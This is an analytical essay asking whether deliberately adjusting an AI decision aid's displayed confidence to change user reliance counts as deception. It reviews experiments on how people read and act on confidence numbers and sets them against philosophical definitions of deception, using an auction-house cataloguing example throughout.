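# Does Deception Require a False Belief? Adjusted AI Confidence Aimed at User Reliance

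## What does it mean to adjust an AI's displayed confidence?

A confidence display is the number an AI system shows a user as the probability that its answer is correct. Decision aids in medicine and other fields attach such numbers to their advice so that the person making the final decision can judge how much weight to give it. The number is usually the system's own estimate, but researchers have tested displays that deliberately depart from that estimate to help people make better use of the advice.

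An adjusted display is a confidence number that a designer has deliberately moved away from an AI system's own estimate to change how users respond. Suppose cataloguers at an auction house use an AI system to help date paintings. The system classifies one painting as Baroque rather than Renaissance and estimates an 80% chance that this is correct, but the screen shows 90%. The designer noticed that cataloguers ignored much sound advice when the number beside it was modest, and raised the number, without changing the advice, so that they would follow the advice more often. A designer who thought cataloguers followed the system too readily might instead show 70%.

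It is not obvious whether the 90% deceives anyone. On the standard definition, deceiving people means causing them to have a false belief. This designer wants to influence what the cataloguers write in the catalogue and has no particular interest in what they believe. Before asking whether that matters, we need to distinguish several things that people ordinarily lump together as "confidence in AI".

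### Belief, action and attitude

The system's 80% deserves attention because it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given that figure are correct. Calibration describes many answers taken together, since any single painting is either Baroque or not. If the designer turns every 80% into 90%, and no other estimate ends up at 90%, then about twenty of every hundred answers shown with 90% will be wrong, while a user who took the display literally would expect ten. Researchers commonly measure such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. A score of zero is perfect. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a system that gives 50% to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help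 users.

Confidence in this sense is the number on the screen, while credence is the cataloguer's own degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the painting is Baroque. Her credence after seeing the screen may be far from the displayed number, because she has also looked at the canvas and has some experience of the system. Reliance is acting on the AI's advice, regardless of what one believes about it. She relies on the system when she enters "Baroque" because the system recommended it.

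Adjusting an AI's displayed confidence can change a user's reliance without changing her credence. Suppose the auction house's software requires a written justification from anyone who overrides the AI when the displayed confidence is 85% or more. One cataloguer ignores the numbers and notes only that the AI favours Baroque, so her credence in Baroque is 0.45 whichever figure appears. At 80% she enters "Renaissance", but if the figure is adjusted to 90%, she enters "Baroque" to avoid writing the justification.

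Credence can also change without a change in reliance. A colleague who does take the numbers seriously thinks the painting is very probably from the Renaissance. A display of 80% would raise his credence in Baroque to 0.3, and a display of 90% raises it to 0.4. He enters "Renaissance" in both cases because 0.4 is less than half. The adjustment changes his belief without producing the reliance the designer wanted.

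*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people select among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a subjective attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. An observer who saw only the Friday cataloguer's entries would wrongly conclude that she trusted the system more at 90%. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls cases like hers "reliance without trust".

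*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that attitudes make behaviour more or less likely but do not determine it. A researcher who measures trust with a questionnaire may therefore wrongly predict that people will follow the advice, and one who measures only behaviour may wrongly infer that they trust its source. Similarly, a finding that more people follow an adjusted display does not show what they believe.

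### The experiment behind the proposal

The proposal to adjust displayed confidence for the user's benefit comes from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They objected that developers optimise AI systems in isolation. A calibrated probability is right for someone who uses probabilities as statisticians do, but many users do not, and they might make better decisions with a different number. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore set out to optimise the person and the system together, treating the AI as a black box and changing only the confidence it displays.

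The study used four tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers. Participants recruited online had to assign a painting to one of two art periods, say which of two American cities a photograph came from, judge whether a snippet from Reddit was sarcastic, or guess a person's income bracket from census data. They answered on a slider that recorded both their choice and their confidence in it. The ends stood for complete certainty in one answer or the other, and the middle for having no idea. After the initial answer, a marker on the same slider showed the AI's advice, and participants could move their pointer or leave it. They earned a bonus that grew with their confidence in correct answers and shrank with their confidence in wrong ones.

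Before changing any display, the researchers measured how people respond to an unmodified one. They collected nearly 7,900 responses from 246 participants and found that people moved the pointer after seeing the advice only about half the time, ranging from 35% on the sarcasm task to 56% on the cities task. This fits a two-stage model. In the activation stage, a person either uses the advice or ignores it. Only those who use it reach the integration stage, where they decide how far to move the pointer.

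The model already had some support from a companion study with over 1,100 crowdworkers, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). Participants received identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label changed how often people adjusted their answers, but made no significant difference to how far they moved them when they did. Activation meant shifting the pointer by at least 3.5% of the slider's length, so it included becoming a little surer of an existing answer as well as changing sides.

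Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained two small neural networks, one for each stage, on the participant's initial answer, the advice, and some facts about the participant such as age and attitude to AI. Given one case in which a person had adjusted their answer and one in which a person had not, the activation network correctly ranked the first as more likely to involve an adjustment more than 81% of the time. The integration network accounted for 73% of the variance in how far people adjusted their answers when they did so. The fitted model predicted the most activation when advice was confident and wrong, because most people start with the right answer and are most likely to adjust it when advice confidently contradicts it.

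The adjustment itself is a function, g, that turns the system's internal score into the number on the screen. The score, A, is the logarithm of the odds that one particular answer is correct. It is positive when the system favours that answer and negative when it favours the other. An unmodified display converts A back into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−A)). The adjusted version has two parameters, α and β, and with α = 1 and β = 0 it is the ordinary sigmoid. Raising α stretches the whole scale away from the middle. Raising β adds a jump at the midpoint. A formula that behaves in this way is

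g(A) = σ(αA + β·sign(A)),

where sign(A) is +1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones.

Take the auction house's display as an example, with values chosen for illustration rather than those the researchers fitted. An estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With α = 1 and β ≈ 0.81, the function multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 2.25. It turns 80% into 90%, but it also turns 55% into 73%, and an estimate barely above 50% into 69%. With β = 0 and α ≈ 1.58, 80% still becomes 90%, but 55% becomes only 58%. Two functions that adjust a strong estimate identically can therefore adjust weak ones by very different amounts. The fitted function had a large β and jumped sharply at the midpoint. The researchers inferred from this that advice is of little use to people until its stated confidence is high enough to activate them.

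Whatever the values, the displayed probability stays on the same side of 50% as the system's own estimate, so the function changes the number but not the recommended answer. It cannot distinguish correct recommendations from mistaken ones, so it inflates the displayed confidence in both.

To choose α and β, the researchers ran their model of human behaviour over the data and looked for the values that it predicted would lead to the best final answers. The predicted gain in final accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for advice that was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%. One would expect a method that pushes people towards good and bad advice alike to help more when the advice is better.

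### What happened when people saw the adjusted numbers

For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave each one either the original or the adjusted advice. Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer rose more with the adjusted advice on nearly all of the tasks, and activation rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the accuracy gains at roughly 2% to 6%, depending on the task, and gives the example of a 70% certainty shown as 80%.

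The researchers then tested the function they had fitted to American data on participants in the United Kingdom, using only the paintings and cities tasks, with 50 participants per task. The table shows the difference between the adjusted and the original display.

| Task (accuracy of the advice) | Final accuracy | Confidence in the correct answer | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (90%) | +8.5% | +0.150 | +0.101 |
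| Cities (87%) | +1.7% | +0.140 | +0.169 |
| Both (89%) | +5.2% | +0.149 | +0.143 |

The confidence column uses the slider's scale, which runs from −1 (certain of the wrong answer) to 1 (certain of the right one), so a gain of 0.149 corresponds to about 7.5 percentage points of probability. With the American and British data combined, both effects were statistically significant. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the adjustment did nothing, was about 0.009 for accuracy and about 4 in 100 billion for confidence. The evidence that people became more confident in correct answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they gave more correct answers. Only about 25 people per task in each country saw each display, so the gap between +8.5% and +1.7% should probably not be given much weight.

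A smaller follow-up tested 100 Americans on the painting task. Some participants saw the original advice, some saw the fitted function, and some saw a constant, with the marker at the same point near the end of the slider whichever answer the AI favoured. The constant therefore gave no information about which answers were more likely to be correct. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.2% with the original advice, from 69.9% to 82.7% with the fitted function, and from 70.3% to 81.5% with the constant. Groups of about 25 are too small to settle much, but the constant did about as well as the fitted function, so it is hard to credit the improvement to a better account of the AI's uncertainty in each case. Strong recommendations from a fairly accurate AI seem to have been enough to produce a similar improvement.

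Several features of the design limit what the results show about real systems. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their model of human behaviour does not capture all real-world settings and that the results would need validation in new ones. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' unaided answers, with a little random noise added, and no AI produced it. The researchers chose this advice because it would be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, and it was roughly calibrated (its expected calibration error was 0.074). In the companion study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which supplied the tasks, participants in the AI group read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the debriefing explained that no AI model had been involved. Telling participants that the advice came from an algorithm was a false statement about its source, which is a separate matter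 from adjusting its confidence.

The participants in the 2022 study also read that the advice was about 80% accurate. It was actually right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, the two tasks with the larger gains, so some of the benefit there may have come from offsetting the understated accuracy. The gains were smaller on sarcasm and census data, where the advice was right 78% of the time.

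Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the displayed confidence was too high. An auction house would eventually discover it, and Li and Steyvers found in *Learning to Trust* (2026) that people who get feedback can learn to correct for an overconfident system. The advice was also better, on average, than the participants' own answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave open whether calibrated advice would be preferable under other conditions. According to Stanford HAI, they think uncalibrated confidence is potentially suitable only when a person and a system work as a team, and Zou, the senior author, accepts that an overconfident system could lead people into mistakes. He responds that even a well-calibrated system cannot prevent rare bad outcomes if its advice is so vague that people ignore it.

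### Is the adjusted number misleading?

The researchers ask whether modifying the AI's confidence misleads the user, but their answer differs between versions of the paper. In one version, they write that they "do not view this as misleading", because a person's sense of confidence may differ from the statistical notion of a calibrated probability. In the October 2022 version, they concede that the AI "can mislead the user". They also describe the change as a nudge, a term from behavioural economics for changing how options appear to steer people's choices without removing any option.

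The denial depends on treating the adjusted number as a translation. Suppose that cataloguers hear "80%" as "could go either way" and "90%" as "probably right". Showing them 90% would then give them a more accurate idea of an 80% estimate than showing them 80%. This argument is respectable, but it relies on a factual claim about credences and fails for any cataloguer who takes the number literally. Describing the change as a nudge requires no such claim, so it would fit even the Friday cataloguer, whose credence never moved. The two descriptions therefore defend the display on different grounds, and evidence for one need not support the other.

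Vodrahalli and colleagues consider an idealised user who overrates her own judgement. She ignores the AI's advice unless its displayed confidence exceeds her own by more than ten percentage points, in which case she adopts both its answer and its number. If she is 75% sure of "Renaissance", she ignores a display of 80% for "Baroque" but accepts anything above 85%. Their procedure makes the smallest increase that gets her to use the advice, and makes none if the inflated number would do more harm than good by their measure, which penalises confident errors heavily. By that standard, the auction house's 90% is higher than it needs to be. But even the smallest sufficient increase gets her to act on the advice by making her more than 85% sure of something that deserves 80%.

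Some of the same researchers had given an earlier warning in the companion study. Vodrahalli and colleagues wrote that if presentation can manipulate how people use AI advice, "miscalibrated beliefs about the AI could harm performance", even if nobody intends it. They were concerned about users' beliefs, and they called for care to keep users from trusting the system too much.

The 2022 experiment does not show which description fits its participants. It measured accuracy by the side of the slider where the pointer ended up and confidence by the pointer's distance from the middle, and both increased. The study therefore does not show reliance changing while belief stays the same. Taken at face value, the results suggest the opposite, since stated confidence changed most reliably.

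The pointer may not show how confident participants really were, though, because of how the bonus worked. The score for an answer was the pointer's distance from the middle, r, positive if the answer was correct and negative if it was not. For someone with credence p in the answer she favours, the expected score is (2p − 1)r, which is largest with the pointer at the very end whenever p is above one half. A participant with a credence of 0.6 who reported it faithfully would put the pointer at 0.2 and expect to score 0.04. By claiming certainty, she could expect 0.2. The companion study's instructions did tell people to let the slider reflect their confidence, and probably many did. But if someone moved the pointer outwards after a 90% display, she could have come to believe the answer more strongly, or become more willing to bet on the same belief. To tell these apart, a study would need to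 measure beliefs and choices separately, using a payment rule under which people earn the most by reporting their credence honestly.

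## What do people believe and do when an AI shows them a probability?

People interpret confidence displays differently. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, some users took "confidence" to mean the probability that the answer was correct, and others took it to mean agreement among sources. Some thought it meant that the AI had verified its answer. In the study's experiment, higher displayed confidence generally led people to trust an answer more and think it more accurate, although the effects were small.

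*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports small effects. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7, averaging about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference was statistically clear but at most about a third of a point.

People can also give a stated figure much less weight than it deserves. In an experiment for *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Participants who believed this could have expected to score about 76% by copying the AI's answers, but participants scored 49.8% after seeing those answers. Each additional point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with the participant's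 own answer. The 76% described the system's overall record rather than any particular answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people convert a number beside one answer into a belief about that answer.

### From displayed confidence to perceived accuracy

Li and Steyvers studied that conversion in 200 participants. Each watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI rated more numerous and with what confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could rely only on the displayed confidence, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They did this 50 times and learned immediately after each judgment whether it was correct.

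The researchers modelled the conversion with log odds, the scale on which the adjustment function in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study also works. Log odds, written logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about 2.20 at 90%. The formula is

logit(perceived accuracy) = b + w × logit(displayed confidence).

The formula converts the displayed confidence to log odds, multiplies by w, adds b, and converts the result back to a probability. The intercept, b, is a person's baseline trust in the AI. It determines how accurate they think the AI is when the display is 50%, because the log odds are then zero. The slope, w, is their sensitivity to the display. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every number at face value. A slope between 0 and 1 means they react too little to differences between displays, a slope of 0 means they ignore the display, and a negative slope means they think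 the AI is less likely to be right when it shows higher confidence.

At the start of the experiment, the average values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI displays 80%, the formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 ≈ 1.56, which converts back to 83%. The table applies the same calculation to other displayed probabilities. Li and Steyvers report only the result for 50%, and the other results are calculated from their group means.

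| Displayed confidence | Perceived accuracy when b = 0.60 and w = 0.69 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 87% | 87% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 93% |
| 99% | 98% |

The displayed and perceived figures agree at about 87%, where logit(displayed confidence) = b/(1 − w) = 0.60/0.31 ≈ 1.94. Someone with these average values perceives displayed figures below that point as higher than shown and figures above it as lower.

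At the auction house, this person would read an honest 80% as 83% and the adjusted 90% as 89%. She already overrates the advice slightly, and the adjustment makes her overrate it more. To leave her with a perceived accuracy of 80%, the designer would have to show about 76%. The defence of the adjusted number as a translation into terms that users understand would therefore recommend lowering the number for her, not raising it. (Whether her misreading amounts to a false belief is a separate question.)

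I would not put much weight on the exact crossing point. In three of the four groups, the average slope on the first trial was between 0.45 and 0.65. With the same intercept, those slopes would put the crossing point between about 75% and 85%. Participants also never stated a probability. The model estimates what they thought from a series of "correct" and "wrong" judgments, and its predictions matched those judgments 75% of the time.

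More importantly, people differed greatly from these averages. The standard deviation was 0.56 for b and 1.8 for w. With b held at 0.60, a person whose slope is one standard deviation above the mean reads 80% as 98%. A person one standard deviation below the mean reads 80% as 28% and 90% as 14%, so raising the displayed probability makes them think the AI is less likely to be right. Some of this spread probably reflects uncertainty in the estimates, but even a much smaller spread would make it misleading to speak of a typical reader.

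Research on decisions under risk suggests a different correction. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Its standard weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where this w is a function and not Li and Steyvers's slope. The researchers set γ to 0.71, a value that earlier work had fitted to people in the United States. The function then gives a stated 80% a weight of about 68% and a stated 90% a weight of about 79%. On this account, the auction house's 90% is almost exactly the right way to convey an estimate of 80%, whereas for the average participant in the dots experiment it made matters worse.

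The two results may describe different things. Economists usually estimate weighting functions from people's choices between gambles, so the functions measure how much a probability counts in a decision. A cataloguer might believe the chance is 80% and still act as cautiously as the theory predicts for someone facing 68%. Nizri and colleagues treat the weight as a perceived probability, but their experiment didn't measure it.

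In the experiment's weather task, 150 people saw a forecast probability of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, people decided whether to approve loans. Nizri and colleagues compared five displays, including raw probabilities, calibrated ones, and calibrated ones shifted to offset the weighting function. People's decisions followed the model's predictions most closely with the shifted display. They reported about the same trust in the model whichever display they saw.

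### Do people follow the number?

Displayed confidence can have a large effect on reliance when users have little else to judge the AI by. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify which of three American cities a photograph showed. (This Li, from a group in Singapore, is not Steyvers's co-author.) The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 participants, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants completed ten practice tasks, a questionnaire and then 30 more tasks, with no feedback on whether any answer was correct.

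| Average displayed confidence | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Adoption means switching to the AI's answer, misuse means switching when that answer is wrong, and disuse means not switching when it is right. The definition of disuse seems to include cases in which the participant had already chosen the right answer, which would inflate the very high disuse rates. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

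The inflated display raised adoption by more than 12 points. But disuse hardly changed while misuse rose by 13 points, so the extra reliance seems to have been almost entirely on wrong answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that inflated confidence improved accuracy, but the advice in their study was much better than participants' own answers. Here the AI's 70% accuracy was only a little better than the 65% people achieved alone.

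Few of these participants noticed anything wrong. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, below the one-third expected from guessing. Most thought its confidence was appropriate. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups, although adoption ranged from about 40% to 70%. As in the rain and loan tasks, the display changed what people did without a detectable change in their reported trust. But a trust questionnaire is too coarse to show that their credence in each answer stayed the same.

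Experts with other evidence may give the number very little attention. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems. On each part of a bonus question, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then decided on a final answer. On one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They said nitrogen, one AI said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen with 87%. The players correctly kept nitrogen.

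Overall, the teams made few mistakes in relying on AI. They failed to use correct help in 3.9% of the 998 cases where they started with a wrong answer and such help was available. They abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the 666 cases where they started with the right answer. These low averages include many easy cases. Teams gave up a correct answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it. They kept a wrong answer in 64.5% of the 31 cases where one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer, so the AI that agreed with them evidently influenced them more than the one that was correct.

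One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what players cited when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between the AIs in about 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, and confidence scores in only about 2%. The decisions based on confidence scores were correct barely more than half the time. Players had good reason not to rely on the scores, because different developers had built the systems and 93% from one didn't mean the same as 93% from another. Gor and colleagues found that when the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence did about as well as chance. Players may have responded to the scores without mentioning them, and the researchers did not vary the scores at random, so the study cannot show how much the scores affected anyone.

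### What happens to people's own confidence

Seeing an AI's confidence can change how confident people are in answers they reach without it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. In the middle stage, participants recorded their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the confidence they reported was not simply a reaction to the number shown for that question.

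Participants' average confidence nevertheless moved closer to the AI's. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in the middle stage and was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start after the AI was removed. The change was weaker among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the end their gap no longer differed significantly from the initial one.

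This matters because the participants were right only about 64% of the time on their own. The AI's 80% confidence was close to its actual accuracy, but a person who becomes 80% confident in her own answers from working with it is overconfident. The experiment had no control group that worked without an AI, so the evidence comes from comparing the same people before and after. However, Li and colleagues found that participants' accuracy didn't change between stages, which counts against the idea that practice made them both better and more confident.

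*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, puts this influence to good use. In its experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormally high number of them is evidence of cancer. Participants judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each, then 100 with an AI's prediction after each, and finally 180 with neither. They knew that the AI was about 94% accurate. Of three equal groups, one saw the AI's original probabilities, another saw a recalibrated version, and the third saw only its classification of each cell as "blast" or "non-blast".

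The model's unaltered probabilities were too cautious given its accuracy, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce human probability judgments. The recalibrated probabilities were below 10% or above 90% on more than four-fifths of the images. Since the researchers produced the calibrated display by altering the model's output, a system's own estimate is not necessarily calibrated.

Only the cautious display improved people's later judgments. The study measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells were blasts. All three groups began with errors between 0.062 and 0.067. The error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious display and barely changed in the other two. In the study's fitted averages, when people in the improved group wrote 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time at the beginning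 and about 77% by the end, so they became considerably less overconfident but were still overconfident.

Participants did not learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy improved by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them, and the cautious display gave no measurable advantage in telling blasts from other cells. They seem to have picked up a general level of certainty from the AI and applied it to every cell. The highly certain display did nothing to correct novices who were already too certain.

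The payment rule makes this better evidence about belief than the slider experiments were. In the final phase, a participant's chance of a $4 bonus was one minus the average squared error of her stated probabilities, so someone who thought something was 70% likely did best by writing 70%. The researchers explained the rule only in general terms, and they measured beliefs after the AI was no longer available, rather than while people were deciding whether to follow it. Still, the change is hard to explain as a change in people's willingness to act on the same beliefs.

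The researchers conclude that a displayed probability both describes the model and affects the person who sees it, and that the best number for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other. They do not think this permits designers to secretly misreport a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available and designers to be explicit about the purpose of any version altered for teaching.

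### Learning to correct the display

The same dots experiment provides the evidence that feedback lets people correct for an overconfident system. Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI, all of which were right half the time. The standard version typically showed about 73% confidence when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident version typically showed 88% and 50%, and the underconfident version 50% and 12%. The reversed version showed low confidence when right and high confidence when wrong.

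| Version of the AI | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident versions of the AI as with the standard one. Those with the overconfident version accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten trials.

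In the model, people adjust b and w after each result. They score the result as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, subtract the accuracy they had expected, and change b by a fraction of the difference. They change w by another fraction of the difference multiplied by the log odds of the displayed probability, so a mistake at high confidence changes w more than one near 50%. Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI make a mistake at 90%. She had expected an 89% chance that it was right. With the average learning rates for the group that saw this AI, the mistake lowers b from 0.60 to about 0.19 and w from 0.69 to about 0.59, so she will read the next 90% as about 82%. Over the 50 trials, the group's average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and their reading of a 50% display fell from about 65% to about 13%.

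The reversed version was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were non-learners, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no better than 60%. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other groups. The non-learners' average slope ended at 0.01, so they had largely stopped using the display without discovering that they should read it backwards. With the auction house's adjustment, a higher estimate still produces a higher display, so it is the kind of distortion that most people in the experiment learned to undo.

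Cataloguers would probably take longer than the experiment's participants. The experiment gave immediate feedback, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so cleanly that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Even the standard version was not strictly calibrated, because answers displayed at 70% were almost always right. The auction house's distortion is much subtler, raising the average only from one mistake in ten to two. Even an accurate 90% produces two or more mistakes in ten about a quarter of the time, so a cataloguer would learn very little from ten paintings, even if someone established the correct period of each one immediately.

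Telling users about the distortion is quicker, but they may overcorrect. In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues (2024) told people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those whose AI was miscalibrated now recognised the miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, adoption fell from 69.6% to 46.1%, well below the 58.8% among people told their AI was well calibrated. Misuse fell by about 10 points, but disuse rose by about 7, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from the gain without the warning.

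These participants trusted the AI's predictions less, rather than simply subtracting ten points from each number. Their average trust was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.2 among people who had received no warning, although the predictions were equally accurate. If cataloguers found out that the auction house had turned 80% into 90%, they might likewise start to doubt the attributions themselves. Raising the number again to regain their trust would make it even less accurate for new colleagues who had not yet learned to discount it.

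## Do the usual definitions of deception require a false belief?

Most of the usual definitions require a false belief, although philosophers disagree about how the deceiver must bring it about and whether depriving someone of a true belief would be enough. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon reviews the main proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). He starts with the dictionary definition of deceiving, which is causing someone to believe what is false, and argues that it is too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it. A speaker who causes a misunderstanding by accident would also be deceiving the listener. For example, Steffi truthfully tells Paul about a Friday talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means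 C. S. Lewis.

Some philosophers accept that Steffi deceived Paul. Many others hold that deception must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not it is intended. Adding intention gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

### Which belief is false?

Suppose a cataloguer at the auction house takes the adjusted 90% literally. She may conclude that the painting is Baroque, that the system puts the chance at 90%, and that nine in ten answers with this figure beside them are correct. The designer has no reason to think she is wrong about the painting, since his own system makes Baroque four times as likely as Renaissance. But he knows that the system's estimate is 80%, because he changed the number himself. If the system is calibrated, he also knows that only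 eight in ten such answers will be correct. If he meant her to believe the figure, he has deceived her about the system, even if the painting turns out to be Baroque. (Whether her being 90% sure of Baroque is itself a false belief is a separate question.)

This is a problem for the defence that the adjusted number is a translation. A cataloguer might reason that the system's estimate is 90%, that such systems usually overrate themselves, and that 80% is about right. Her credence in Baroque is then exactly what the real estimate supports, but she still has a false belief about what the system estimated. The defence works better for someone who reads "90%" as "probably right" and doesn't think about the estimate behind it.

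Mahon discusses two similar cases in connection with lying. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" may intend to convey only that it is a bad time to call, but then he must believe that the visitor understands the phrase that way. A speaker who thinks a listener distrusts him may say something untrue so that the listener will arrive at the truth. Neither speaker intends to cause a false belief, so neither lies on the traditional definition. A designer who wants to use this comparison needs grounds for thinking that his users will interpret the number as he expects. He could hardly have such grounds for all users, because people in Li and Steyvers's dots experiment interpreted the same number very differently.

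Now suppose that a colleague never looks at the confidence figures. He acquires no false belief from the display, so the designer has not deceived him. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so it applies only if the person comes to hold a false belief. "Lie" is not, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The designer has at most tried to deceive the colleague, and only if he wanted the colleague to believe the number.

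The same screen can therefore deceive one cataloguer and not another, so whether it deceives has to be judged for particular users. In Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, most of the people who saw inflated confidence did not notice the inflation, so they were probably closer to the literal cataloguer than to her colleague. The trivia players, who seldom cited confidence scores, may have been closer to the colleague.

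An attempt to deceive can also fail because the intended belief happens to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which Mahon uses as an example, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man is. Something similar could happen to a designer, because a system's own estimates may be too cautious, as the unaltered probabilities in the blood-cell experiment were. If the auction house's 80% answers were right 90% of the time, a designer who raised the figure to 90% to exaggerate would give users a true belief about how often such answers are right, though they would still be wrong about the system's estimate.

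### Changes to the traditional definition

The traditional definition requires deceivers to think the belief they cause is false. Critics consider this too strict. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. It seems natural to say he deceived her. The philosopher Thomas Carson therefore proposes that deceivers need only intentionally cause a false belief that they don't hold themselves. Mahon does not think such examples require changing the definition.

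Carson's revision makes little difference to the 80% painting, since the designer already knows that the displayed figure isn't the system's. It matters more for weak estimates, such as one barely above 50% that an adjustment function described earlier turns into 69%. A designer who accepts the original estimate has no real opinion about that painting's period. Suppose he wants the 69% to convince a cataloguer that the painting is Baroque, and it does, but the painting is actually from the Renaissance. Under the traditional definition he has deceived her only about the system, but under Carson's he has also deceived her about the painting. The revision doesn't change the case of the colleague who ignores the figures, because he still acquires no belief.

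People can also deceive by causing someone to keep a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 paper *The Intent to Deceive* proposed one of the broadest definitions, which includes cases in which a person would have given up a mistake "but for the act" of the deceiver. Carson and Mahon also accept this kind of deception. At the auction house, a cataloguer may already believe, from the vendor's brochure, that the system is right nine times in ten when it clearly favours one period. An honest 80% would have corrected her, but the adjusted 90% confirms what she already thought. The designer has then deceived her about the system's accuracy without giving her a new belief. Her colleague may have read the same brochure, but the honest figure wouldn't have corrected him because he wouldn't have looked at it.

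Mahon's own definition is narrower in that it requires the false belief to rest on evidence that the deceiver brought about to cause it. Imagine that Andrew wants Ben to believe there are vampires in England. He could produce the belief by drugging Ben or operating on his brain, but that would not be deception. On this view, getting Ben to read someone else's book in defence of English vampires would not be deception either. If Andrew wrote the book himself and Ben believed it, Andrew would have deceived him.

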